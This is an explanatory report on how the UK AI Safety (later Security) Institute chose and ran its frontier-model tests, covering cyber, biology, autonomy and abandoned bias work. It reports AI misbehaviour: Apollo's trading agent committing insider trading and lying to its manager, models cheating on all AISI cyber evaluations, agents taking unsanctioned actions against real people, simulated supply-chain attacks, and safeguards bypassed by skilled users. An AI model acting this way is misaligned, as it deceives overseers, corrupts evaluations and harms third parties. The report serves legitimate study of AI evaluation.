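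This is the strongest evidence that the supply of expertise affected the scope. A risk had to meet both conditions, so even one that AISI considered serious would have had to wait if nobody available could test for it. AISI added that its first agenda left out other risks, and that it would build the capacity to work on them in time. It did not name them, so the document doesn't show which had to wait for lack of skills and which AISI considered less serious.

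The criterion's wording also doesn't show whether AISI chose the risk or the partner first. AISI may have chosen biology because it already had biologists, or it may have chosen biology and then hired them.

AISI also wrote in the same document that it had scoped and prioritised its agenda "based on engagement across industry and academia", but did not say whom it had consulted. "Industry" could well include the companies whose models AISI wanted to test. AISI did not mention engagement with civil society, where many people who study discrimination work, although it listed civil society among the groups with which it would share information.

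AISI took most of its testing headings from the government's October discussion paper, which had covered misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems, and added the strength of safeguards. Expertise could therefore affect the work under each heading more than the choice of headings, with mixed results.

Disinformation is a case where supply does not explain much. The October paper had listed it under misuse. In February AISI limited its misuse work to chemistry and biology on one side and cyber attack on the other. Yet Faculty had experience of detecting Islamic State propaganda online, and Apollo had recommended tests for misinformation and political persuasion. Detecting propaganda is a different skill from measuring how well a model writes it, but AISI had somewhere to start. It justified its choice by the scale of the possible harm. (It did keep a related question, whether models can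 persuade or deceive people, under autonomous systems.)

A lack of skills is an even weaker explanation for how bias was handled, because AISI's researchers had already built a test for it and societal impacts remained on the agenda, with a research director in charge.

The idea that available expertise set the scope of testing fits loss of control best. In October officials described this risk as hypothetical and hotly disputed, but three partners already had tests or demonstrations for it, and all three considered it a central problem. Without them AISI might still have put autonomous systems on its agenda, but it would have had little to show at the summit and few methods to build on.

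### What the companies agreed to

Even skilled testers needed the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. By June, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised access, but officials still had to negotiate the technical details, TIME reported.

The government first asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and study its inner workings. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. If they gave the weights to one government, others might also demand them.

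Officials dropped the request once it was clear they could run their intended tests through a chat interface. They privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. They had concluded that they needed the companies' goodwill because they had no legal power to demand access.

Testing through a chat interface meant that the models would run on the companies' own computers, where staff might watch the tests. Some researchers worried that a company could then adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the government's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information.

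In the biology tests, testers could not ask about a dangerous virus if the question itself was secret, so they asked about a harmless one. Irving told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on the harmless virus could do the same for the dangerous one. That inference is reasonable for general laboratory skills but less certain for safeguards, because a model may answer a question about a harmless virus and refuse the same question about a deadly one.

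The agreement took months to put into practice. In September the Frontier AI Taskforce wrote that the companies had committed to "deep model access", but at the end of October it was still working with them to secure that access. According to Hogarth, nine companies agreed at the summit that governments should test their next models before and after release. By January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch.

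This access was enough for question sets, red-teaming, attempts to get round safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a novice, but not for searching the weights of a company's private model for signs of danger. As late as January 2025, AISI lacked the equipment and expertise for much of that work, as well as the access, and Irving said that some experiments could take place only inside the companies. Developers of open models publish their weights, so AISI could examine those without anyone's consent, but the most capable models of 2023 were not open.

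The access that companies gave did not favour tests for biological risks over tests for bias. A tester needs only a chat window to ask a model for career advice for a rich teenager and a poor one, then compare the answers. According to the AI Safety Institute, the companies had agreed to tests of societal impacts as well as national security. The limited access did restrict how far a bias test could go, because a chat window does not show what data the company used for training or how the model responds to millions of real users. Researchers need that information to find out where a bias comes from and whom it harms.

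There is no public evidence that a company vetoed a subject in 2023. But voluntary access can make testers cautious, because a company that dislikes how it is treated can withdraw it. Irving acknowledged that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies and that this was hard to avoid in a voluntary system.

The AI Security Institute has since gained closer access through further agreements. Its *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a research partnership, announced in December 2025, that includes shared data and joint publications. Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research among the outside experts that test its models, so an evaluator that helped the government in 2023 was now also working for one of the companies the government tests.

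## How the tests for biological misuse, cyber attack and autonomy worked

The UK government feared that misuse of frontier AI could lead to "significant harm, including the loss of life". Testers can't stage such an event, so they measured something easier to observe, like how many microbiology questions a model answered correctly. The test is useful only if what it measures is closely related to the danger.

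Only two of the early misuse tests compared what people could do with and without a model, and neither showed that having one gave a clear overall advantage. Models have since improved so much that none of the 2023 scores describes current systems.

### Splitting a cyber attack into tasks

The taskforce wanted to know whether a chatbot could help a novice carry out a cyber attack. Its contractor Trail of Bits divided each stage of an attack into tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program or getting stolen data out of a network. According to the AI Safety Institute, each task was scored by comparing a model's performance with that of experts.

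AISI concluded that the models of the time might make a novice more capable or faster at a limited number of tasks. It gave the example of asking a model to invent a person for a simulated social network. The result was highly convincing, and a user could have produced thousands more with little effort. This is an odd example for a test of cyber attack, since fake personas are mainly used for disinformation, which AISI left out of its misuse work. Most people could also invent one such persona themselves, so the model mostly added speed and scale.

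The scores were based on security experts' judgement, and nobody measured how well people did without a model. A model that did a task half as well as an expert would get the same score however well novices could do the task with a search engine. The model could help them a great deal if they did it only a tenth as well as the expert, but it would probably add little if they already did it half as well.

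Scores for separate tasks are also weak evidence about a whole attack, because an attacker has to get through every stage. If a model independently had an 80% chance of success at each of ten steps, it would complete all ten only about 11% of the time. An attacker who could retry a failed step would do better. Still, splitting attacks into tasks gave officials a list of skills they could retest as models improved.

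### Microbiology questions and web search

In biology, the fear was that a model could give expert advice to someone who wanted to cause an outbreak. AISI's own researchers gave 101 microbiology questions to a series of models from 2021 to 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%.

The comparison was only between models, so the result shows rapid improvement, but not whether the best model knew as much as a biologist, or more than a novice could look up. Some of the improvement may have had little to do with biology, because many of the 2021 models, which came out before ChatGPT, were poor at answering direct questions on any subject. Answering a question about a laboratory technique is also much easier than carrying out the technique.

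The AI Safety Institute (AISI) also compared models with web search. The two often gave users broadly the same information, though the models were sometimes faster. The models had an advantage in some uses because they could coach people. Someone whose experiment has failed can describe the problem to a chatbot and get advice on it, whereas a search engine can only find advice that has already been published. But the models were also frequently wrong, so AISI thought they might make a novice less capable. It published no figures for this comparison, so it is unclear how often the coaching helped or the errors did harm.

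AISI did not say who made the comparison. It credited Trail of Bits and Faculty in its account of the misuse tests but did not mention Gryphon Scientific, the taskforce's life sciences partner, which would have been well placed to make the comparison. Gryphon's findings for the government do not appear to be public.

### RAND's study of attack planning

RAND, another of the taskforce's partners, ran a more rigorous comparison. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, tested whether access to a chatbot helped people write a better plan for a biological attack. They used models from the summer of 2023 and worked without classified information. The study had four steps:

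1. The researchers wrote four scenarios, each with a fictional group of attackers, its aims and its resources.
2. They gave each scenario to three teams of three people. One team had only the internet, while the other two also had one of two unnamed chatbots. Most teams were meant to include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models.
3. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write its plan.
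4. Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They met to discuss their disagreements and then scored the plans again.

The biologists judged whether the science would work, and the security experts judged whether the group could carry out the operation. Because an attack needs both parts to succeed, Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two scores and took the square root. A plan with 9 for one and 1 for the other therefore scored 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5.

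The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. The difference of 0.22 points had a p-value of 0.64, which means that if chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. No plan reached 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory.

Twelve teams is a small sample, and their scores ranged from 1.98 to 5.11. Mouton and colleagues thought that the people on a team probably mattered much more than whether it had a chatbot. Calculations from their published figures show that access to a chatbot could have had any effect from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. Even a gain of 0.8 would have left the average plan far below satisfactory. The study is therefore better evidence that chatbots did not turn poor plans into good ones than that they made no difference, for which the evidence is weak.

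Three extra teams also had chatbots. Two of them, whose members had relevant operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, came last and third from last among all 15. The third, skilled at getting round a model's safeguards, scored highest, at 5.24. Judging by the chat logs and interviews, though, its success came mainly from careful reading of published research. Only four experts scored its plan, without the discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar drop would have moved it out of first place.

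The lack of a difference has several possible explanations. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. The study was therefore partly a test of the chatbots' safeguards as well as their knowledge. A determined attacker might have got past those safeguards, which AISI and Faculty found easy to bypass in 2023. The participants may also have been poor substitutes for real attackers. Or a biological attack may be so hard to plan that no chatbot of the time could have helped much. Mouton and colleagues noted that a database covering 50 years lists more than 209,000 terrorist attacks, of which only 36 involved a biological weapon, with a median of zero deaths.

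The study also covered only planning. Laboratory work would probably have been harder, and a model might help with it either more or less than with planning. Mouton and colleagues recommended monitoring newer models. In an article on the limitations of such studies, Walsh (2024) quoted RAND as concluding that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, which is a broader claim than a study of 12 teams can establish.

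A year later, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached a very different conclusion about newer models in another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They used a different kind of evidence from the earlier publication, so better models may not fully explain the different conclusion.

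### The agent that failed at phishing

The autonomy tests began with a different fear. ARC Evals, now called METR, worried that a model capable of autonomous replication might spread and improve without any clear limit, and that the damage might be hard to predict or control.

Its testers chose 12 tasks that such a model would probably need to be able to do. The easiest was finding a password in a set of files, and one of the hardest was retraining another AI model to handle longer texts. They built four agents by connecting GPT-4 or Claude to software that let the model run code, edit files and browse the web. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones.

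ARC Evals chose the tasks so that an agent would probably need to be capable of almost all of them to survive and spread on its own. Failure was therefore reassuring, but success would not have proved that an agent could replicate itself in the real world. The reassurance also covered only the agents tested, and ARC Evals thought that better software or further training could make them more capable. It had already seen something similar when the launch version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI's extra training was meant to make the model helpful and harmless.

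One of the tasks became a demonstration at the summit. The agent had to get a volunteer student's login details through phishing (tricking someone into revealing private information online). It planned the attack by itself and, in one attempt, researched the student accurately and drafted an email. But the AI Safety Institute reported that the agent failed to finish setting up an email account and that its fake university website was not very convincing. In the attempt ARC Evals described, the agent researched someone else with the same name and then got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web page.

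To keep the experiment harmless, the testers did not let the agent email anyone outside the organisation or put its websites online, and they planned to write the student's replies themselves. A successful attempt would therefore have shown that the agent could complete the steps, but not that it could deceive a real person.

### The trading agent that lied

Apollo's demonstration was about deception. An AI system that hides its actions from the people in charge of it would be hard to control, even if it could not copy itself.

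Apollo put a language model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio in a simple text simulation. The model had been told that insider trading was illegal. It then received messages saying that poor results could bankrupt the company, and a simulated colleague told it about an unannounced merger. It bought the shares 70% of the time. When its manager asked whether it had used inside information, it often lied, after writing in a private notepad that it would be better not to admit it.

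The result was striking because nobody had told the model to lie. But Apollo had designed a situation that gave it an incentive to lie, and the 70% rate applies only to that situation. The AI Safety Institute reported no comparison with, for example, a version without the pressure or human traders in the same position. It warned that this was a single example and did not show how likely such behaviour was in real use.

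In February 2024, three months after the summit, AISI made a similar point about all the demonstrations shown there. It wrote that their purpose "was not to present robust evaluations research" but to show a broad audience what current models could do and what the next ones might do. Testers can demonstrate a risk with one clear case, and can choose the most striking, but to evaluate a model they also have to establish how often the behaviour occurs and under what conditions.

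### Which tests existed before the taskforce

The autonomy test was based on trials that ARC Evals had already run on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, included results from an earlier version of the method. ARC Evals published the 12 tasks in August, before it became a partner of the taskforce.

Security specialists commonly divide attacks into stages, but Trail of Bits produced the cyber test's breakdown and scores for the government. RAND, by contrast, was already studying attack planning when it became a partner, which may be one reason the taskforce wanted to work with it.

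Officials depended less on particular partners for misuse tests than for autonomy tests, because they could have asked almost any security firm or microbiologist to help write a first misuse test.

### The tests of May 2024

AISI's May 2024 results for five models filled some of the gaps in the earlier tests. In cyber security, AISI replaced the experts' judgements with capture-the-flag puzzles, which a model either solves or does not.

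In chemistry and biology, it wrote more than 600 private questions. Some were basic, while others required knowledge of specific papers, laboratory experience or an understanding of how to automate biological work. This time the testers compared the models with human experts, who had PhDs or relevant work experience and could use web search and spend up to an hour on each question. Most of the models did about as well as the experts, and two did worse.

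The comparison had weaknesses. Only two or three experts answered each question in three of the four subject areas, and the AI Safety Institute used another language model to mark the answers. This marker almost never passed an answer that people had judged wrong, but it was less reliable on partly correct answers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, its agreement with human markers was 0.52, compared with 0.8 between human markers.

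A model with an expert's knowledge will not necessarily make a novice dangerous, because the novice still has to ask the right questions, notice mistakes and do the practical work. AISI acknowledged that it had mainly tested knowledge retrieval, and it was already running human uplift studies.

For autonomy, AISI sorted tasks by how long they would take an expert software engineer. Two models completed between 20% and 40% of the tasks that would take less than an hour, and a third model completed under 10%. The two better models completed none of the long tasks, which could take an engineer up to 20 hours. They often started with a good plan but did not test their work properly or failed to correct early mistakes. Sometimes they treated part of the task as finished when it was not.

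METR supplied some of the short tasks and all of the long ones except one, which AISI wrote itself. AISI had many more researchers by then, but it still depended on one outside partner for most of its hardest autonomy tests. This dependence was easier to check than in 2023 because METR had published examples of its tasks.

### Results from 2025

By the end of 2025 AISI had repeated many of its tests on newer models. The figures in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, show how quickly the early scores became outdated:

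| What AISI tested | Early result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for someone with less than a year's experience | Under 9% solved (late 2023) | 50% solved |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% solved (late 2023) | Over 40% solved |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% success (early 2023) | Over 60% success |
| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below the score of PhD-level experts (2022) | About 60% above it |

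The percentages in the last row are relative to the experts' score. The experts answered 38% of these difficult questions correctly, so a model 60% above them would have scored about 61%.

AISI had also compared people using a frontier model with people using only the internet, a comparison that most of the 2023 tests lacked. It asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions) for a virology task. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are not the same as probability. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% in the model group.

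This is much stronger evidence of uplift than AISI had in 2023, though it concerns written instructions for one kind of laboratory work. RAND's teams had to plan an entire attack, so the two studies are not a simple before-and-after comparison. AISI also found that novices with a model could succeed at difficult tasks in a real laboratory, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The heavier users may have been more motivated, but this result covers practical work, which question sets do not test.

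By then, AISI had built its own tests for self-replication, called RepliBench. The tasks include passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power. Models did best on the early stages, such as getting money and computers, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. The tasks are simplified, so success does not prove that a model could do the same in the real world. AISI had not seen any model try to replicate itself spontaneously.

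### Cyber attack and autonomy in 2026

Cyber scores rose even faster the following year. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model solved 73% of expert-level tasks in April 2026. No model had solved any of them before April 2025.

AISI had also begun to test whole attacks. It built a simulated company network in which a model must complete 32 steps to take full control, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in three of its ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts a few weeks later. That version also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

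These simulations partly solve the problem with Trail of Bits' separate tasks, because the model has to link every step itself. But they are easier than attacking a well-protected organisation. The model starts with access to the network, no one defends that network, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

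AISI also tracks the length of cyber task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. METR uses a similar approach for software tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

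AISI could no longer measure precisely by how much. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of them. AISI had also limited how much text a model could process on each task, and without that limit the success rates were too high to calculate a task length. In 2023 models had been too weak to complete the hard tests, but by 2026 AISI needed harder tests to tell the best models apart.

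AISI also had to check how the models got their scores. In July 2026, it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may not always reflect the skill a test is meant to measure.

Open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published, are a concern even when they aren't the most advanced, because the developer can't withdraw them once people have downloaded them. In July 2026 AISI estimated that two recent open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

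In 2023, the phishing agent could not finish setting up an email account. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that in late July 2026, agents in two of AISI's cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off some of their safety filters. Its technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), recorded 19 such actions across 122 attempts. The actions were unsuccessful, and AISI knew of no real-world harm. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. These attacks target software or services that other organisations rely on.

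## What happened to the tests for bias and social harm

AISI kept repeating its cyber, biology and autonomy tests on newer models. It also ran two studies of bias in 2023 and presented them at the Bletchley summit, but it does not appear to have published a later round of either. In February 2025 the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias.

### The people who came to study social harm

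The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops new ways of governing technology, was one of the Frontier AI Taskforce's first partners. According to the taskforce's *First progress report* (2023), the non-profit's co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, came on secondment to help develop "a range of social evaluations for frontier models". The taskforce did not say which harms these evaluations would cover.

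The non-profit had worked on public participation in AI. In October the taskforce listed, among recent publications by its team and partners, a project in which members of the public helped write the principles an AI model should follow. The UK government raised a similar idea in AISI's founding paper of November 2023, suggesting that AISI might build platforms to collect public input on how models are trained and how their risks are assessed. The secondees may have proposed this, though the government did not say so.

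It is unclear what evaluations the two secondees completed. When AISI described its summit demonstrations, it credited outside partners for much of the work on misuse and autonomy but did not mention the Collective Intelligence Project. Secondees work inside the host organisation, so AISI may have counted their work as its own.

Rumman Chowdhury's recruitment was announced on 30 October, two days before the summit. She ran Humane Intelligence, which she had co-founded, and had led Twitter's team on machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability. She had also led a large public event in the United States where people tested chatbots for flaws. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's *Second progress report* (2023), she was to work on safety infrastructure and the evaluation of societal impacts. Unless she had started work well before the announcement, she could not have contributed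 much to the summit demonstrations.

"Societal harm" was much more prominent at the summit than among the taskforce's partners. It was one of the four areas covered by the summit's ten-minute demonstrations, but only one of the 11 partners worked on it.

### Stereotypes in generated images

The two bias studies covered different kinds of harm. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 pieces of computing research in *Sociotechnical Harms* and sorted the harms into five groups, including representational and allocative harms. A model causes representational harm when it portrays a group in a stereotyped or demeaning way, and allocative harm when it affects what people get, such as jobs or income.

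AISI began with representational bias, which it called "representative bias". It repeated an academic study of image generators, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*. In that study, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, for photos of the faces of people with various traits and occupations, and generated 100 images for each prompt.

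For the occupations, they wanted to know whether the model merely reflected inequality in the workforce or exaggerated it. They measured this in four steps:

1. They took photographs of real people who had stated their own race and gender.
2. They used CLIP, the software Stable Diffusion relies on to connect words with pictures, to turn each photograph into a list of numbers. They then averaged the lists for each group.
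3. They assigned each generated face to the group whose average it most resembled.
4. They compared the results with American employment statistics.

By this measure, 99% of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56% of real ones. All of the generated nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants were female. The percentages are rough because the method sorted every face into only two genders and three races.

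Users could not reliably correct the stereotypes by changing the prompt. When Bianchi and colleagues asked for "a white poor person", most of the images still showed people with darker skin.

AISI gave the same prompts to a newer and wider range of models. It kept the first 12 images from each model, which prevented the testers from choosing the worst examples. But 12 images are too few to measure a moderate bias. If a model showed women in 20% of its pictures of pilots, for example, a batch of 12 would contain no women about 7% of the time.

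The AI Safety Institute found that the newer models made better pictures but that the bias persisted. Some still responded to the prompt "a poor white person" with mostly non-white faces. The institute published no percentages, so readers can't tell whether the bias had decreased.

### Career advice for two teenagers

AISI designed the second study itself, to test whether a chatbot's career advice depends on a teenager's sex or social class. The testers wrote profiles of teenagers with different school interests, hobbies and personalities. They had the model act as the teenager's friend, as some companion apps do, and recommend one main career. Then they changed the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations and compared the recommendations.

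AISI published figures for one teenager, who was interested in French and history:

| Parents | Diplomat | Historian | Any other career |
|---|---|---|---|
| More affluent | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| Less affluent | 13% | 74% | 13% |

Each percentage is the share of the model's answers that recommended that career (the last column is 100% minus the other two). A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single answer from each version would prove little. AISI did not say how many answers it collected.

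The test isolated the effect of class by describing the same teenager to the model twice and changing only the parents' jobs. In real life, richer and poorer teenagers may also differ in their schools, grades and confidence, so a careers adviser who treats them differently may be responding to any of these. In the test, a gap of 80 percentage points must come from the change in jobs, provided there were enough answers to rule out chance.

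It is less certain that the model was responding to class itself. A parent's job also suggests contacts and knowledge of a profession, which might lead a model to recommend diplomacy to a diplomat's child. Testers could check this by giving the parents several well-paid and several poorly paid occupations. AISI did not say which occupations it used.

This is a test of allocative bias because the model's advice could change what the teenager earns. AISI wanted a concrete effect it could measure and named the difference in earnings, but it did not publish an estimate in pounds or test whether real teenagers would take the advice.

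Later research suggests some people do follow such advice. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues found in 2025 that people said they had followed an AI model's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. A separate experiment on moral advice found people were less likely to accept it when the model justified it badly, so a teenager might reject a poorly explained recommendation.

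The larger weakness is that AISI published only one example. It gave no average across the profiles and no figures comparing boys and girls. The French and history student may have been the most striking case.

More recent studies make the general result more credible. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) used a similar design on a much larger scale in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*. They asked six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to act as a school counsellor and rate students from 1 to 4 on questions such as likely future career. They changed only the label attached to the student and collected 243,000 answers.

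They also included a neutral version, "a student", which shows whether a model favours rich students, penalises poor ones or does both. For plans after graduation, the models did both. When given almost no other information about the student, the models rated a low-income student 0.59 points below the neutral one and an affluent student 0.39 points above it, a gap of almost one point on a four-point scale.

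More information reduced the bias. Adding ordinary grades and attendance figures to the description reduced the average effect of the labels describing class from 0.31 points to 0.08. The models seem to have used class as a substitute for missing information. This may help explain AISI's large gap, since the institute's description of its profiles mentioned interests, hobbies and personality but not grades.

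Adamczyk and colleagues made the models answer with a single letter, which is not how a teenager would use a chatbot. But *Where Should I Study?* (2025) found a similar pattern in university recommendations. For "low-class" profiles, one model, Mistral, suggested universities with a 41% lower reputation score than for "high-class" ones.

AISI's reason for leaving the subject was therefore not that developers had solved the problem. Repeating its career test would have taken few resources and would probably still have revealed bias.

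### How the definition of societal impacts changed

In November 2023 AISI planned to evaluate societal impacts including bias and discrimination, psychological effects, privacy, manipulation and effects on democracy. The government promised to build on the work of organisations that already studied such harms, including the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the Ada Lovelace Institute. It also suggested that AISI might develop ways to check training data for bias.

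AISI later described the work differently:

| Date | Societal work | Place of bias |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Six kinds of harm, from privacy to discrimination | A stated priority |
| February 2024 | Effects of AI on its users, and the tasks they use it for | Only in the account of the summit studies |
| May 2024 | No results, but research "underway" on effects on users | Absent |
| November 2024 | "The impacts on society" | Absent |
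| February 2025 | A new focus on security and crime | Explicitly not a focus |
| Research agenda, online in August 2026 | Human influence and societal resilience | Absent from the six risk areas |

AISI's February 2024 wording could include bias, since unequal career advice is clearly an effect on users. AISI also described its two bias studies in the same document. But it said that in building on those studies it would focus particularly on "psychological and epistemic impacts". A chatbot that makes someone lonelier has a psychological impact. Epistemic impacts are effects on what people believe and how they form those beliefs, such as when a chatbot persuades someone of a falsehood. Neither term naturally describes a chatbot that gives poorer teenagers different career advice.

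AISI also changed who led the work. Its chair, Hogarth, wrote in *Third progress report* (2024) that he and Chowdhury, "who we announced as a Research Director in October", had agreed to find other ways of collaborating. He said this was partly so that she could continue to focus on her other projects, and gave no other reason.

The work on societal impacts went to Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist, who studies how the brain produces thought and behaviour. Wadham College's announcement of his appointment, *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (2024), gave misinformation and effects on mental health as examples of what AISI would examine. The new focus suited his expertise, but it is unclear whether he chose it or AISI chose him because it already wanted to study these effects.

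The AI Safety Institute's May 2024 results had no section on societal impacts. The institute called these results a selection, but the list of tests in its progress report from the same day included none on societal impacts either, which suggests that it had not held back a bias test.

Part of the reason may have been practical. AISI needed human participants to study effects on users, and in February it was still setting up ethical oversight and data protection for that research. Such studies also take longer than asking a model a set of questions. This doesn't explain why there was no bias test, because AISI could have run its career test on the same five models without recruiting anyone.

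The founding paper had also suggested that some societal evaluations would take place after a model's release, using data on its use and reports of incidents. AISI was concentrating on tests before release, when such data does not yet exist. That was a reason to put off broader studies of discrimination, but again not a reason to delay the career test.

In November 2024, four months after Labour replaced the Conservatives in government, AISI's leaders still listed effects on society among the subjects of its evaluations, and they were also funding research on systemic risks. But in *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI focused particularly on "the gravest of risks", and they did not mention bias.

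### The 2025 renaming

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Freedom of speech had not been among its four priorities in 2023, so the government was ruling out free-speech work that the institute had not planned to do.

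Kyle said in the same press release that the institute's work "won't change". Hogarth, still its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle went further in a ministerial statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), saying that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

This description is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, in which an earlier government made discrimination a priority for evaluation. It fits AISI's published results better, since they had included no new work on bias after the two summit studies. The renaming brought the official scope closer to what AISI was already doing.

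AISI changed its emphasis under the Conservatives, a year before "safety" in its name became "security". The renaming then ended any official commitment to work on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, one of the organisations whose work AISI had promised to build on, was among those who objected, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Some later accounts give the renaming a larger role, including *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which argues that it removed civil society's concerns from AISI's scope.

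In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) gave two reasons for leaving bias out. He wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, and that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the department's work on AI assurance, which promotes ways of checking that AI systems are safe and reliable.

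The challenge was small and ended within months. It had "recently concluded" by 1 July 2025, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2025). It had provided just over £465,000 for new ways to reduce bias in four sectors, slightly less than the value of the taskforce's 2023 contract with Faculty alone.

In November, Narayan (2025) said in another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the challenge had also helped the equality and data protection regulators develop their guidance. The government was now relying on existing regulators to find and address bias in their own sectors. A regulator can investigate an employer that uses a biased recruitment tool, but this is different from testing the most capable general-purpose models for bias before release, which AISI had been in a position to do.

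As part of the renaming, the government set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office to work on problems such as fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. People were already suffering these harms, so the government had not simply dropped present harms in favour of future ones. Unlike bias, these harms were crimes, and so fitted an institute concerned with security.

### Human influence and societal resilience

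AISI still studies social harm. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, which was still online in August 2026, lists six risk areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence.

AISI's work on human influence consists mostly of laboratory studies with human participants. AISI wants to know whether models can persuade or deceive people, whether users form one-sided emotional bonds with models, and whether models can influence users without their noticing. In one study, people and a chatbot play a game in which a detective questions another player to work out that player's gender. The other player may have instructions to lie. The game lets AISI compare how well people and the chatbot deceive others and detect deception.

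AISI also plans to return to career advice, as part of an evaluation of whether AI models' advice on health, relationships or careers improves or harms users' wellbeing. In 2023 it asked instead whether two otherwise identical teenagers would get different career advice. A wellbeing study could miss that kind of bias, because poorer and richer users might be equally happy with recommendations that lead to very different incomes. To find the bias, researchers would have to compare the advice each group received.

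In May 2024, under the previous government, AISI announced a programme to make society more resilient to the risks of AI. It began its research on societal resilience in 2025. Its researchers draw on data, interviews and field observations to track how people and organisations use AI. They study risks including overreliance on AI, unreliable advice that endangers health, and economic instability caused by labour market changes. They focus on sectors where people may encounter AI without being able to control it or consent to it.

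Much of the AISI resilience team's agenda overlaps with what AI ethics researchers study. Labour is one of their main subjects, and automated welfare decisions are a typical case of AI that people can't refuse. A researcher on the team could probably study discrimination in those decisions without changing the agenda, but AISI does not list discrimination among its examples.

AISI may be less likely to test for bias because one of its criteria favours risks that the most advanced capabilities make much worse. More capable models are clearly more useful to hackers, but it is unclear whether they are also more prejudiced. Adamczyk and colleagues found that bias varied considerably between models, and suggested that this might reflect how developers trained them. But AISI also looks for severe and widespread harm, and even a small bias could affect many people if millions ask the same model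 for advice.

### After AISI had its own staff

Bias work disappeared from AISI's published results after February 2024, and a shortage of expertise does not explain why. In the summer of 2023 the taskforce could have said that it had nobody to test for bias. But by February 2024 AISI had two dozen researchers, its own career-advice test, and a research director for societal impacts whose team included behavioural and social scientists. If a lack of expertise had been holding back the bias work, that work should have grown from then on.

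This counts against the simplest version of the argument that the supply of experts determined what was tested. A narrower version still fits the evidence, because the societal work moved towards psychology after Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist, took over from an expert on AI ethics. But if his expertise changed the direction of the work, the influence came from AISI's own leadership, not from a contractor or a secondee from a safety non-profit.

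The borrowed evaluators could still have had a lasting effect. AISI did not replace its early recruits with independent staff. Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI in 2023, became its chief technology officer. Early recruits also usually help choose later ones, and an organisation that begins with tests for cyber attack and autonomy is likely to look for people who can improve them. AISI was recruiting leaders for its cyber and safeguards teams in February 2024.

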